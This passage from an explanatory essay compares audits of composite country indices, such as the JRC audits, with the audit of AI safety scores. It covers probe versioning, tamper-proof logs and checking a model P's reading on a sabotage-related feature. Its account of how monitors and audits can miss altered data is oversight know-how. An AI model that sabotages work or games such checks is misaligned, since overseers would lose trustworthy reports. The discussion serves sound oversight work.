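Adeleke and colleagues were more careful when they changed their index of responsible AI. The 2026 edition is structured differently from the 2024 edition, so they don't compare countries' overall scores between the two. They compare only evidence that exists in both, such as whether a country has a policy on children's rights and AI, and they reclassified some of the older evidence to fit the new definitions.

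An AI developer can usually do better than this, because it can rerun tests on old checkpoints. When the formula changes, the developer can run the new version on the last few checkpoints, run the old version on the new checkpoint, and publish both series. This works only if the developer has kept the checkpoints, the test conversations and the probes. The version number should cover the probes and the benign reference as well as the weights, since a probe can become less reliable while the formula stays the same.

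A score that depends on an outside index can change even if the developer changes nothing. The capability slider uses version 4.3 of such an index. If model A's capability were 50 instead of 65 in a later version, its score at w = 0.5 would rise from 56.1 to 67.1. The developer should record which version each score used and recalculate every model's score when the version changes.

### What an outside audit can catch

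An audit by the Joint Research Centre (JRC) is an established way to get a second opinion on a country index. The JRC had advised on more than 100 composite indicators by the time of *Behind the numbers*, its article about auditing an index of the UN's development goals. One recent audit is *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025), which covers an index that combines 78 indicators for 139 economies. *JRC Statistical Audit of the 2025 Network Readiness Index*, the fifth audit of that index, examines whether the index's structure makes statistical sense and how much the main modelling choices affect the results.

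An auditor of a safety score could run the same kinds of checks on the saved signals. This would give overseers a test whose ranges the developer didn't choose.

However, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) generally audits an index only when its developers ask, so developers with the most to hide can avoid an audit. Its advice also isn't binding. For example, *JRC statistical audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024), which covers an index of humanitarian crises, lists improvements that the developers "could consider".

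Adeleke and colleagues show how developers can reasonably decline such advice. Their index went through a "pre-audit" with an adapted version of the JRC's tool, not an audit by the JRC itself. One indicator, on fairness, had a correlation of 0.93 with its group's score, which made it somewhat redundant. The team considered giving it less weight but kept equal weights because they are simpler to explain. They published both the finding and their reason, so readers can disagree with the decision.

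A bigger limitation is that a statistical audit doesn't check whether the underlying data are correct. It would probably have missed the changes to China's data, since the altered values were plausible and the formula hadn't changed. Checking data points at random wouldn't have helped much. If three of 490,000 are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

It would be more effective to check every edit someone made after seeing a draft result. For a safety score, the auditor should have access to a log that the scoring team can't alter, and should rerun the probes on the conversations behind any reading that could change the decision. For P and Q, the auditor would start with the conversations that gave P its 12 on the sabotage-related feature. The auditor also needs a list of the discarded readings, with the reason for each.

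Even then, the auditor would check only that the developer calculated the score correctly and reported it fairly. Someone would still have to compare the feature's readings with the model's behavior to find out whether a reading of 12 is related to sabotage.
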